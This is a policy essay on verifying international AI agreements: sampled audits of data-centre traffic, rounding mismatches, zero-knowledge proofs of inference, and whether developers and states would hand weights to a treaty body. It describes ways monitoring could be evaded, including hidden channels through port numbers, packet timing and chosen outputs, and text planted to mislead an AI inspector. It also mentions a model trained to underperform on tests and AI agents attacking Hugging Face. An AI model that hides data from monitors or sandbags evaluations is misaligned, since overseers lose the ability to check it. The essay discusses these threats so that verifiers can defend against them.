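Under the strictest alternative to custody, nobody from the treaty body examines the model. The body checks the developer's account of its computing using hashes, signed records and mathematical proofs. An enclave's signed report is one such record, but it depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer, so researchers have looked for methods that could work between countries that distrust each other's chips. Most of the monitoring equipment has been proposed but not built. Proofs about language models are already possible, and became much faster in 2026.

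### Recording everything and re-running a sample

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how two hostile governments could check each other's data centres. The design relies on network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. An audit would go as follows:

1. Taps around a group of AI computers hash everything that goes in or out, a few packets at a time. The hashes travel to the verifier over an optical fibre. A splitter gives the developer the same signal, so the developer can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else left.
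2. The developer keeps the traffic itself, in readable form, with a list of what each part contains.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to an isolated room in the data centre.
4. The developer supplies the matching records, the weights and the settings it used.
5. Three sets of computers, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party, check the records against the hashes and run the model again.
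6. Software checks whether the work was allowed.
7. If all three sets agree, a short result leaves the room, and both sides see it.

Each side relies on its own computers and watches what the others send out, so they don't all have to trust the same chip. The parts that both sides must inspect, such as fibre splitters, contain no electronics.

Cankaya's rule is that confidential data never leaves the facility, even encrypted. This is stricter than the proposal by Harack and colleagues for a neutral data centre, which would receive encrypted files. The rule makes sense because anyone who obtains an encrypted copy can keep it and wait for the key to leak. But it also requires an audit room at every monitored data centre, and Cankaya acknowledges that each room is another place where secrets could leak.

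The treaty body's staff would never see the weights, but a computer they supplied would read them. In that respect, the audit room is like a jointly guarded cluster with stricter limits on what comes out. The three sets of computers could fit in three server racks, so they would be practical to guard closely.

Under this design, a developer that cannot produce a record matching its hash fails the audit. If the re-run gives a different output, the parties investigate, since the cause could be a false record or a technical fault. If the three sets of computers disagree, no result leaves the room. A dishonest machine could disagree on purpose to send a signal, one bit at a time. This would be far too slow a way to steal a model but might reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question, so the parties would have to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

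### A recorder for the cables

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, whose first author is also Cankaya, describes the recording device in more detail. It would sit between the data centre and the outside network. Hashing alone would not be enough, because a developer could hide messages in parts of the traffic that nobody checks. For example, every internet connection carries a port number that the sender can choose fairly freely, and choosing between two ports sends one hidden bit. At 1,000 connections a second, a developer could send about 10 megabytes a day this way.

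The device therefore overwrites these spare fields with random numbers. Each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result. The device also releases packets on a fixed schedule to stop anyone from signaling through their timing.

Hashes can leak information too. Someone who can guess the contents can hash each guess and check for a match. If each hash covered a standard message containing one token, a verifier could find the token by trying all 200,000 or so in the model's vocabulary. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* recommends putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together.

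The paper estimates that a data centre with 100,000 GPUs (the chips that run AI models) would send out at most 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. Hard drives to store that much would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The researchers built only a software simulation, not a working device, and it handled about 39 megabits a second. A single typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built equipment that does part of the job at full speed. According to the paper, a demonstration should take a small team of engineers a few months.

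Even a perfect recorder records only the traffic on the cables it is attached to, so the data centre would also need guards and shielding, as a jointly guarded cluster would. The recorder makes it hard to get the results of forbidden work out of the building, but it does not directly stop the work.

### How many records to check

Re-running everything would take roughly as much computing as the original work, so the verifier checks a random sample. Suppose 1% of the records are false and a check always recognises a false one. The chance that a single check misses is 0.99, and the chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

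1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The total number of records does not matter, so 300 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million. Cankaya gives these figures for other sample sizes:

| Random checks | Chance of a catch if 1% are false | Chance of a catch if 0.1% are false | If all checks pass, the false share is probably below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.99% |
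| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 0.03% |

"Probably" here means with 95% confidence. If the checks recognise only half of the false records they examine, the chance that 300 checks catch at least one falls from 95% to 78%.

Sampling is good at finding violations that use a lot of computing. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, one day's 300 checks, if all were clean, could just about rule out a violation using 1% of the work, or 2,000 GPUs. After 30 clean days and 9,000 checks, the smallest violation that could be ruled out falls to about 0.03%, or 67 GPUs, if each record stands for the same amount of computing. That is far below the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues set out to detect.

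Random sampling can miss rare violations. Cankaya assumes that such a fleet answers 17 billion requests a day. Even if 10,000 sampled answers all passed inspection, about five million others could still be violations, and one of those could explain how to make a pathogen. A treaty that banned particular uses, however infrequent, would need more than random sampling.

### When honest runs don't match

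The audit relies on the same model giving the same output whenever it runs on the same input, which is often not quite true. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

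AI chips add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the machine is processing at once. A different order can slightly change the total, which can change the choice between two almost equally likely words. The rest of the reply may then be completely different.

A verifier that insisted on an exact match would therefore accuse honest developers. If one honest record in a thousand failed to match, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time, and 10,000 checks would produce about ten. Cankaya thinks an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as cheating. But if faults were common, a cheating developer could blame any failed audit on a fault.

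Accepting near matches lets the developer hide a message by choosing among the acceptable outputs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that even a fairly strict check leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes the developer controls every output, but the paper describes the leak as by far the largest remaining in its design.

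Most of the mismatch is predictable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran open models, including versions of Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek, on various Nvidia chips with ordinary software. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when they used the same type of chip, software, number format, division of work between chips and number of simultaneous requests. The content of the other requests made no difference. Most of these settings stay fixed while a service runs, so the developer would only have to add the number of simultaneous requests at each step to its logs.

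Repeated runs differed only with some routines for compressed models, which add numbers in whatever order the numbers arrive. The same compressed model gave identical results with another routine, so a treaty could rule out the unpredictable ones.

The verifier may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitated every rounding step and predicted the exact results of four types of Nvidia chip. It worked for a complete pass through Qwen 3 4B, a small model, though Cankaya had not yet tried to make it fast. Imitating chips from other manufacturers would take the same painstaking work.

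Developers could instead use software that always adds numbers in the same order, however many requests arrive together. An early version reduced output by about 20%, but DeepSeek reports that the software for its V4 models causes very little slowdown.

### Proofs that need no audit room

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer show that it ran a model correctly without putting the weights on any of the verifier's machines. The verifier knows the question, the reply and the hash of the weights, while the weights themselves and all intermediate results stay private. To make the proof, the developer writes the computation as a huge set of equations and commits to every number in them. Random challenges, which the developer could not have predicted, then combine the equations into a few that are quick to check. If any step was wrong, the combined equations will almost certainly fail. Further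 random numbers disguise the values the developer has to reveal.

Checking a calculation can take much less computing than repeating it. Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 tables of numbers in the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications. Testing a claimed answer with one random column of numbers takes about 300 million, and a wrong answer would almost certainly fail. Proof systems use similar methods to check calculations on numbers the verifier cannot see.

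Making the proof is the slow part. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports a measured time of about 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small, a tiny model, reading 16 tokens on ordinary processors. Systems built for graphics chips are far faster. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports results for a new system of the same name and compares it with FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a possible tool for checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI, among other uses. The table also includes zkLLM, a 2024 system that Cankaya uses for cost estimates.

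| System | Model | Time on one GPU | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

Frontier models are probably several times larger than the largest of these. Closed developers rarely publish sizes, but *How to serve trillions of tokens for trillion-parameter coding agents* (Cai, Frye and colleagues, 2026) puts models capable of automating software development at trillions of parameters. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only 16 billion of its parameters for any one token, which makes it faster to prove than its total size suggests. If a frontier model used ten times as many parameters per token and proving time rose in proportion, FlashProve would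 need about 92 seconds for 1,024 tokens. One GPU could then run a day's 300 checks in less than eight hours.

Model size alone therefore no longer rules out sampled proofs, but text length still might. Coding agents can work through hundreds of thousands of tokens, and part of the computation grows with the square of the length. Solberg's longest test covered 16,384 tokens and took 398 seconds. By default, a FlashProve proof also checks only one output token, the one after the 1,024-token passage.

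Proving every reply is impractical. FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). At that rate, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs would need at least 14 million more. But proving one reply in 100,000 would add less than 0.1% to the fleet's work and still provide 170,000 checks a day.

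Some of the fastest methods don't keep the weights secret. Solberg warns that about 20,000 proofs like Sable's would leak a closed model's weights, a number that a treaty body making 300 checks a day would reach in under ten weeks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a whole run of a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds, where zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one, but each of its proofs includes some of the weights. These methods suit open models, which a treaty body could download anyway.

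Rounding is a more awkward obstacle. Both Sable and FlashProve avoid it by proving a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases. FlashProve's version disagreed with the original in 6.8% of cases on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. If a developer served customers with the original but proved the whole-number version, a 6.8% disagreement rate per token would mean that fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies matched. The developer would therefore have to serve the version it could prove and accept some loss of quality. Proving the original's exact rounding is still an open problem, according to Cankaya.

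Proofs about training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 130.6 seconds to prove the operations it covers for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token sample. A frontier training run processes trillions of tokens, so a verifier could check only scattered pieces of it.

A proof can establish that a certain model produced a certain reply, so it would replace the audit room. It would not replace the taps, because it cannot establish that the developer's machines did nothing else that day. Cankaya keeps proofs as a backup, for use if they mature.

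### What a clean audit would establish

After a clean audit, the treaty body could report that the machines behind the taps had run the committed model on the recorded inputs, except for a share of the work too small for the sample to detect. Such an audit deals with the substitution problem better than custody does, because re-running a weak declared model would not reproduce the replies customers got from a strong one.

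The body could not report whether the model was dangerous, and someone would still have to test it. Cankaya treats checking that a model is on an approved list as mechanical, but deciding whether it belongs there as a matter of judgement.

The obvious reply is to include the test in what the developer attests. The developer commits to its model, the verifier sends an agreed set of questions, and the audit room or a proof establishes that the committed model scored 41. The time and money needed for a proof are manageable. At Sable's speed, proving 1,000 answers of 4,096 tokens each from a 32-billion-parameter model would take one GPU about 26 hours, and at Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per answer it would cost $64.

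This narrows the gap considerably, especially if the treaty defines compliance as a score on a fixed test, but it does not close it. A developer that makes the proof itself has to see the questions, so the verifier can use them only once. A valid proof can also certify a misleading score. Cedar, the model that researchers trained to underperform, did get low marks on its tests, and a proof would have confirmed them. The agreed test will also miss problems that nobody has thought of. The verifier could require the developer to train the model on a few correct answers first and attest that step too, but it would know to require this only because earlier experiments had shown that such training exposes some kinds of underperformance.

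Cankaya's audit room is more flexible than a fixed test because it can run any program the two sides have approved. The program could be an AI inspector that reads the private records and answers questions about them. Cankaya cites a protocol that limits such an inspector to four answers: true, false, unsure or error. A treaty body could then ask whether a model had helped with a forbidden kind of research without seeing any customer's messages. But the developer could plant text in the records to mislead the inspector, and a one-word answer gives a human investigator very little to follow up.

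Like a sealed copy on the developer's premises, the room would also allow later retests, and those done in the room could cover old traffic as well as old models. Traffic takes up far more space than weights, so a treaty could reasonably require developers to keep every declared model for decades but traffic for only a year or two.

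## The conduct of developers and states: who would hand weights over

Developers rarely give outside testers a copy of a closed model, one whose weights they keep secret. In November 2026 Trask and colleagues, who included staff of Google and the auditing nonprofit AVERI, wrote that they knew of no outside evaluator who had received readable frontier weights in order to protect a benchmark. An evaluator would have had a good reason to ask for them, since it could then have run its questions without the developer seeing them.

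But this covers only one reason for wanting the weights. Trask and colleagues add that many evaluators receive direct access for certain high-stakes tests, such as reading or altering a model's internal activity. This access tends to go to people with deep ties to the developer, including its own employees. A treaty body's inspectors would have no such ties, and a rival government would object if they did.

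### Closed weights on other people's computers

The weights of many closed models are already stored on computers that the developer doesn't own. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's Claude models and runs them in accounts that Anthropic cannot access. Since 2025 Google has also offered Gemini on machines in customers' own buildings, some with no internet connection. A bank or ministry can therefore hold a copy of the weights, encrypted and protected by Nvidia's enclaves.

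Some weights have gone to a government laboratory. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for American nuclear weapons scientists to use. OpenAI staff with security clearances were to advise on some of the work, and the machine later moved to a classified network. The laboratory wanted the model for research, not inspection, but OpenAI still let a closed model run on a government computer.

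Developers evidently will give a copy of their weights to a recipient they trust when they gain something from the arrangement. These recipients pay the developer or answer to its home government, and none was sent to check whether the developer is breaking the rules. A treaty body would lack much of what makes them acceptable.

Government testers can hold open weights without anyone's consent. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published test results for three DeepSeek models whose weights anyone could download.

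### Do the reasons for refusing hold up?

Trask and colleagues attribute developers' caution to the money invested in the weights, the intellectual property they contain, and abilities that someone could misuse. Trade secrecy is a good reason to refuse a readable copy. An owner who shares a secret in confidence usually keeps legal protection, but only as a right to sue, which is of little use against an international organisation with legal immunity or a foreign intelligence service. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to refuse an enclave, because Google already accepts one in its customers' buildings.

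Developers can also point to their duty to keep weights secure. An extra copy makes that harder, but a treaty could require outside testers to certify the vault before any weights arrived. A developer that still refused would need some other reason. Thiergart found in 2025 that some researchers kept weights on their laptops, and a company where this happens would struggle to rely on the security objection alone.

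Developers have two fears about liability if a treaty body's copy of their weights is stolen. Someone harmed by the thief's use of the model might sue them, though governments could shield them from such claims. They could also lose an asset worth billions, and inspectorates like the OPCW accept no liability for leaks.

The hardest objection to answer is that a rival state's nationals would work for the body. The US government has acted on a similar fear inside an American company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Two weeks later the department exempted those employees, certain trusted partners and the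 partners' foreign staff for one of the models, Mythos 5.

Vetting can reduce the problem. States may reject individual IAEA inspectors, though they can abuse this right. In September 2023, Iran barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. A veto works tolerably well for inspection visits because the agency can send someone else, but in a vault holding several countries' models, the same staff would guard all of them. If the United States rejected all Chinese nationals and China rejected all Americans, the vault would have to recruit elsewhere, even though most people who know how to run and test frontier models work in those two countries.

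Developers who publish their weights have few of these worries. A treaty body could download the files, and the nationality of its staff would hardly matter. These developers may still want to protect training data and unreleased models. The body would also have to check that the published model was the one the developer used.

Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, while the leading American ones mostly keep theirs secret. If a treaty required every company to deposit its released models, the Chinese companies would give up almost nothing and the American ones a great deal. The US government would have an obvious reason to refuse, and the Chinese government's acceptance would be little evidence that it was willing to open a secret model.

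### What regulators can already demand

Some trade agreements bar governments from demanding source code as a condition of entering their market. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, as signed, also covers algorithms expressed in the code. It has a broad exception that lets a regulator or court require a company to preserve its code and make it available for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against disclosure. The corresponding clause in the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade pact, covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure.

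Source code clauses in trade agreements would probably do little to stop a treaty body from taking custody of weights. Weights are numbers that a program uses, and it is doubtful that they count as source code. Even if they do, states that sign an AI treaty can agree on an exception to their own trade rules. The United States and China have no such clause between them. China belongs to RCEP, an Asia-Pacific trade agreement that only lists source code as a subject for discussion.

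The European Union has gone further than most in compelling access. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are insufficient or when it wants to investigate risks on a European scale. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under the Act's timetable, from August 2026 the Commission could fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

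Article 92 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention weights. The Commission might argue that "technical means" include a copy of them, but the wording fits access on the developer's systems much better. Under the Act, authorities must also protect the confidential data they obtain and delete it once they no longer need it. Deleting the weights would undermine the main benefit of custody, which is the ability to retest a model years later. The Act doesn't cover military or national security uses.

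### Would the American bills give the government a copy?

Members of Congress put forward three major proposals on frontier AI in 2026, and none had become law by 4 December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news outlet Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require developers to publish descriptions of their models, undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government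 evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

As described, these measures do not give the government possession of weights. Audits, approvals and resident evaluators can work while the weights stay with the developer, although a regulator with a general power to evaluate models might later ask for a copy.

Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate that September. The bill would let the Energy Secretary demand the weights, code and training data of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. A rich company might pay the resulting $365 million or more a year to protect its weights, so the ban on deployment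 is the greater threat.

The bill would set up a classified testing programme for seven years, but it has no rules on how to guard the weights, when to return them or what to do with them once the programme ends. It also doesn't provide compensation for a leak. Two senators from opposing parties were evidently willing to let their own government take a copy, but that isn't good evidence that they would let an international body do the same.

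### Export controls after November 2026

An American developer would need its government's permission, or at least its inaction, to send weights to a treaty body abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created an export category for the weights of closed models above the same 10²⁶ threshold. The law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, lists 18 foreign destinations for which officials would presume approval, including the Netherlands but not Austria or Switzerland. Officials would therefore have presumed approval for exports to a vault in The Hague, but denial for exports to one beside the IAEA in Vienna or the UN in Geneva.

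The Commerce Department never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the change took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed the export category for weights.

That leaves developers with less certainty than it might appear, because the June order to Anthropic didn't rely on the Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Secretary issued it by letter, citing powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on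 Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A developer could agree to deposit its weights with a treaty body and then receive a similar letter the day before shipment.

Mayer Brown describes the order as legally novel, mainly because it treated remote use of a model as an export. The department had advised since 2009 that remote use of software was not an export. A customer of Anthropic sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. Supporters of custody can take little comfort from these doubts, because sending weights to another country is much closer to an ordinary export than letting someone type questions into a website.

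American export law can also restrict on-site review, because it can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. If the June order had still been in force, a French inspector using a terminal in Anthropic's office would have needed a licence. An AI treaty would have to override such rules even if no weights moved.

The November rule also restricts foreign data centres that use American chips on behalf of Chinese companies, which could matter if a treaty body tested a Chinese model. The restriction starts at 12 million points on the department's scale of computing power, or about 760 H100s, and a test on 16 H100s would use only about 2% of that. But Singapore, a plausible neutral host, is one of five countries to which the rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips.

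### What Washington and Beijing have said

American policy has been hostile to international control of AI. In September 2025 White House official Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised global governance of AI. The United States has since opened a dialogue with China, but has not offered to let foreign inspectors see American models. American developers can be quite accommodating to their own government. In June 2026 a second developer limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who the partners were.

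China's government talks more warmly about international institutions. Dong, an academic at Tsinghua University, quotes President Xi's speech in Shanghai that July, which linked AI to "shared prosperity and common security". But supporting common rules is different from offering to hand over weights. China can already make generative AI providers explain their training data and algorithms to its own regulators and give those regulators technical help. In 2020 it also added personalised recommendation technology to its export control list, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok, and it could add model weights too.

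Dong gives a fair account of why each government distrusts the other's preferred method. Beijing considers tests built around American companies' closed models inseparable from those companies' interests. Dong also complains that access to Mythos has followed geopolitical camps more than safety records. Chinese promises that no outsider can check do little to reassure Washington. Dong concludes that the two governments should build means of verification without waiting for trust, which would take a long time to develop. Scientists from China, the United States and other countries would design tests together and use cryptographic proofs that don't reveal the weights.

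This proposal comes from a scholar, and Beijing has not adopted it. But it fits China's interests, since a Chinese company could prove claims about a secret model without putting the weights in an American-made enclave. It would suit American companies for the same reason. The remaining dispute would be over who chooses the tests, which Dong expects to stay contentious.

Expert opinion offers only indirect evidence on who would accept inspection. Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society for *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), and 98% agreed that developers of artificial general intelligence should undergo third-party audits of their models. But approving of an audit in principle is a much smaller commitment than letting an international body keep the model.

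### What has changed refusals elsewhere

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of rivals sharing sensitive technology when it suited both. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could do so without revealing how the weapons worked. AI companies could likewise share a method of testing for dangerous abilities, but a model's weights have no harmless part that a company could hand over separately.

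Reciprocal agreements have given countries access that one-sided demands could not. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured underground nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, 25 years after their governments had failed to agree on a handful of inspections a year. The Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over each other's territory, was reciprocal too. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the observed country could inspect the aircraft and its sensors beforehand, or supply its own plane. Both arrangements resemble on-site review with equipment that each side has checked. Reciprocity would work best for AI if each country had secret models of similar value, which is less likely while many of China's best models are public.

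China changed its position on another kind of secret, company audit files, under the threat of losing a market. For more than a decade, Beijing kept American inspectors from properly examining the files of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of state secrecy. Under a 2020 American law, those companies faced removal from US exchanges. In August 2022 the two governments signed an agreement, and that autumn more than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reading complete files. The inspectors chose which audits to examine and could retain information as needed, which gave them a limited form of custody.

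For AI, the European Union is better placed to use this kind of pressure than either of its main rivals. American developers want European customers, and the Commission already has a legal right to request access. China has much less leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic because they don't offer their services there.

States have given up dangerous materials for money. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel, earning billions of dollars over 20 years. Russia no longer needed the uranium. An AI developer that deposits a copy of its weights keeps its model, so the payment would have to cover the risk of a leak, and no one can yet price that risk reliably.

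A crisis can make governments and companies more open or more closed. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI invited investigators in and gave them records. The June order against Anthropic came after another company told officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards. Within days, Washington had shut out every foreigner. A government that has just learned that a model is more dangerous than it thought may let inspectors visit, but it will probably be even less willing to send the weights abroad.

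## Proposals for custody, from banned models to sealed copies and split keys

Most draft AI treaties deal with chips or training and contain little about who should hold a model's weights. The main exception is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), under which states would hand some models to an international body (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

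### What the drafts require

The MIRI treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations and put runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under the supervision of a Coalition Technical Body. A state with a supervised run "will provide checkpoints of the model" (versions saved during training) on request, including the finished model. This amounts to additional custody, because the developer keeps its own copies. The details would go in an annex that nobody has written yet.

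Inspectors could not take data or storage devices from the training site, so the body would get a model only if the state supplied it. The body would run its tests in its own facilities or in monitored data centres, and using the data centres could make a transfer unnecessary.

The draft is less clear about who else could see the model. Under Article XIII, states will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. But Article X requires the body to pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If that includes weights, the United States would receive any checkpoint a Chinese developer gave the body. Scher and colleagues probably did not intend this, since their examples are declarations, inspection results and similar records, but a negotiator would want an explicit exception for weights.

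*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text that accompanies the 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same handover clause but a stricter secrecy rule. Its agency would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation, and would then give every member enough information to judge the case. The agency could also repeat declared work at its own facility, which would require having the model there at least briefly.

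In both drafts, the handover clause mostly covers models that are hardly worth stealing. DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, three times the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. Developers could keep using these stronger models without depositing them, unless they trained them further, which the drafts also count as a training run. If a company trained an old frontier model further with 5 × 10²² calculations, it would have to declare the run, and the body could ask for the resulting model.

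Elsewhere the MIRI treaty controls chips instead of weights. A state that broke the rules might have to give up AI hardware. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and either remove its large chip clusters from its territory or permanently disable them, but no clause mentions its weights. Clusters of up to 16 H100s would not be monitored, partly because they would take two years to reach the training limit. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, and 16 H100s can hold a trillion-parameter model, so a departing state could keep its best model and a cluster just big enough to run it.

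Scher and colleagues also sketch how the United States and China might work up to such a treaty. In an early stage, the two governments would every year exchange confidential information about their most consequential AI systems, but would not share the weights or algorithms.

A second proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), would have national AI safety institutes or other public bodies audit models above a computing threshold, with access to at least some of the models' internals. States would have to pause development of any model whose risks the institutes found unacceptable. The proposal does not address who should hold the weights. The paper also discusses having each institute test the models developed in its own country and accept the others' results, because only its own staff may have the necessary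 security clearance. No weights would cross a border, but each government would have to trust its rival's institute, and the lack of such trust is a main reason for wanting a treaty body.

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for AI agreements, and its policy tables do not include custody of weights. The comparison covers only hardware controls and leaves out the handover clause in the MIRI treaty, one of the eight, so the omission isn't evidence that the idea is unpopular.

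### A laboratory that owns what it builds

Scholefield and colleagues review three plans that would avoid the handover by letting only an international laboratory build the most powerful models. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would reserve training above 10²³ calculations for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and ban it for everyone above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would reserve training above 10²⁴ for a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would set limits by risk instead of computing. Only a joint laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could go above an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls existed.

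Such a laboratory would have sole custody of its models from the first day of training, and no company would have to surrender a copy. But it would be a developer, with the usual reasons to overlook faults in its own work, so a separate inspectorate would have to check it. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory from their treaty's rules. The monopoly would cover only future models, and Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights are public, already exceeded Bilge's upper limit in 2024.

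Member states would probably want to use what they had paid for. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers sending trained weights to licensed companies or agencies in each participating country, if security were good enough. Monitors would check that the licensees did not copy the model or train it to do dangerous things. The paper compares this to President Eisenhower's idea of an international bank for nuclear material. The comparison works for the monitoring but not for the supply, because a laboratory that sends weights to 20 licensees creates 20 more copies to guard, whereas a bank that lends out uranium has less left.

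### Keeping a model at a few monitored sites

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue for concentrating weights, which is easy to confuse with custody. They discuss rules about how a model is used, such as a ban on using it to design weapons. To check such a rule, a verifier has to know about every running copy and confirm that each has the required oversight. They think the most promising way to track the copies is to hold the weights at a small number of monitored sites, perhaps only the data centre where the developer trained the model.

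Under this plan, the weights stay with the developer in its own country. The treaty body monitors what leaves the building and does not need a copy. Taking custody would work against the plan by adding another site that holds the weights.

The developer's government would still control the building, so it could expel the monitors and keep using the model. Security would also have to stop that government from secretly removing a copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest international cooperation on security and estimate that the necessary work would take one to five years. A developer would have to let foreign experts study its defences and give up some business, such as Google's sale of Gemini for use in customers' own buildings.

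Two methods have been proposed for keeping track of a model that runs in many places. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips could decrypt them, though the chips may not be secure enough. More speculatively, a monitored centre could run one layer of the model while other computers ran the rest. Nobody could then use the model without the centre unless they could replace the missing layer, which might not be hard. If the layer only multiplied 10,000 inputs by fixed weights and added them up, someone could calculate the weights from about 10,000 suitable pairs of inputs and outputs, just as two equations can determine two unknowns. Real layers are more complicated, but someone who had recorded enough of a layer's inputs and outputs could train an imitation.

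### Five uses of custody

The table compares five situations in which a treaty body might want a model for longer than a test.

| Use | What custody could add | Best alternative | Type of custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a banned or withdrawn model | Later findings about what it could do | A sealed copy on the developer's site, with a split key | Sole |
| Settling a dispute | A repeat test of exactly the same model | A hash and a sealed copy | Additional |
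| Protecting a failed developer's models | Protection from neglect or a reckless sale | Custody by the home government | Sole |
| Holding a jointly built model | Protection from seizure by one partner | A data centre that the partners guard together | Sole |
| Taking a model in an emergency | A copy beyond an attacker's reach, or one to test defences on | Shutting the model down and sending investigators | Usually additional |

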